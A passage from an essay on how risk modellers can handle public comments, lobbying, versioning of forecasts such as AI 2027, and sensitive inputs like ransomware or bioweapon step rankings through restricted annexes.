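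Organised lobbying is another worry. Suppose the firms that would have to pay for the safeguard in the small example send 500 identical letters, claiming that the median damage per success is $300,000 instead of $1 million. That value would lower the mean harm to about $56 million, so the $60 million safeguard would no longer be worth buying. But 500 copies of a claim are no better evidence than one. Loss records from each firm would be evidence, though firms with small losses would be more willing to send theirs. The modellers can ask commenters to disclose who pays them, publish the effect of the proposed value, and request records from firms that didn't write.

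Reviewers with a stake in the outcome can also be right. The power industry's institute and the Union of Concerned Scientists leaned in opposite directions on nuclear power, and a regulator who ignored both would have missed two detailed technical reviews.

### Answering comments

Modellers can promise to consider comments and then ignore them, as the reactor study's team did. Publishing a log of every comment, the reply, and the effect on the estimate makes this harder. The log is easier to keep if each commenter names the assumption, proposes an alternative and gives evidence.

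Nobody can reply at length to 1,800 pages, so modellers can group similar comments and start with those that could change the decision. In the small example, the critic who believes there are only 40 attackers should get an answer before the one who thinks attempts succeed 7% of the time, not 5%, because the second correction would only strengthen the case for the safeguard. An outsider can then check a random sample of the replies. If a quarter of the replies were evasive, a sample of 20 would almost certainly include at least one evasive reply.

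Critics also need a fixed version of a model. Lifland apologised for updating the *AI 2027* model without announcing it, after titotal had written most of the critique. Titotal noticed that the code seemed to start each simulation on the current date, so the same run might give a different answer a week later. A dated copy of the code, stored with its inputs and results, would solve both problems.

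When a forecast is updated, readers need the old and new results side by side, calculated the same way. Lifland and colleagues complain that several newspapers compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median of the new one, which exaggerated the change. They concede that they hadn't displayed the matching figures prominently.

### Details that could help attackers or rivals

Some inputs are dangerous to publish. SaferAI's ranking of the steps at which ransomware attacks fail helps defenders decide what to protect, but could also help criminals decide what to practise. The ranking is fairly general, so the harm is probably small. A similar ranking for biological weapons, with the reasons for each number, could be much more useful to an attacker. Companies also worry about giving useful information to rivals, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for cutting material from METR's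 November review.

Modellers can move sensitive details to a restricted annex for vetted readers. If four steps of an attack have success chances of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the public version could give only their product, about 30%, with its range and the kind of evidence behind it. Outsiders could still test whether the conclusion would change at 10% or 60%, but they couldn't tell which step's estimate was wrong or whether the modellers had counted one obstacle twice. The public version should state how much the result depends on the annex, and vetted readers should be free to say publicly whether they agree with the 30% figure.

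Vetting also excludes people whose usefulness nobody could have predicted. A list of approved readers for *AI 2027* would probably have left out a physicist working in their spare time. Letting anyone apply and giving reasons for each refusal would help.
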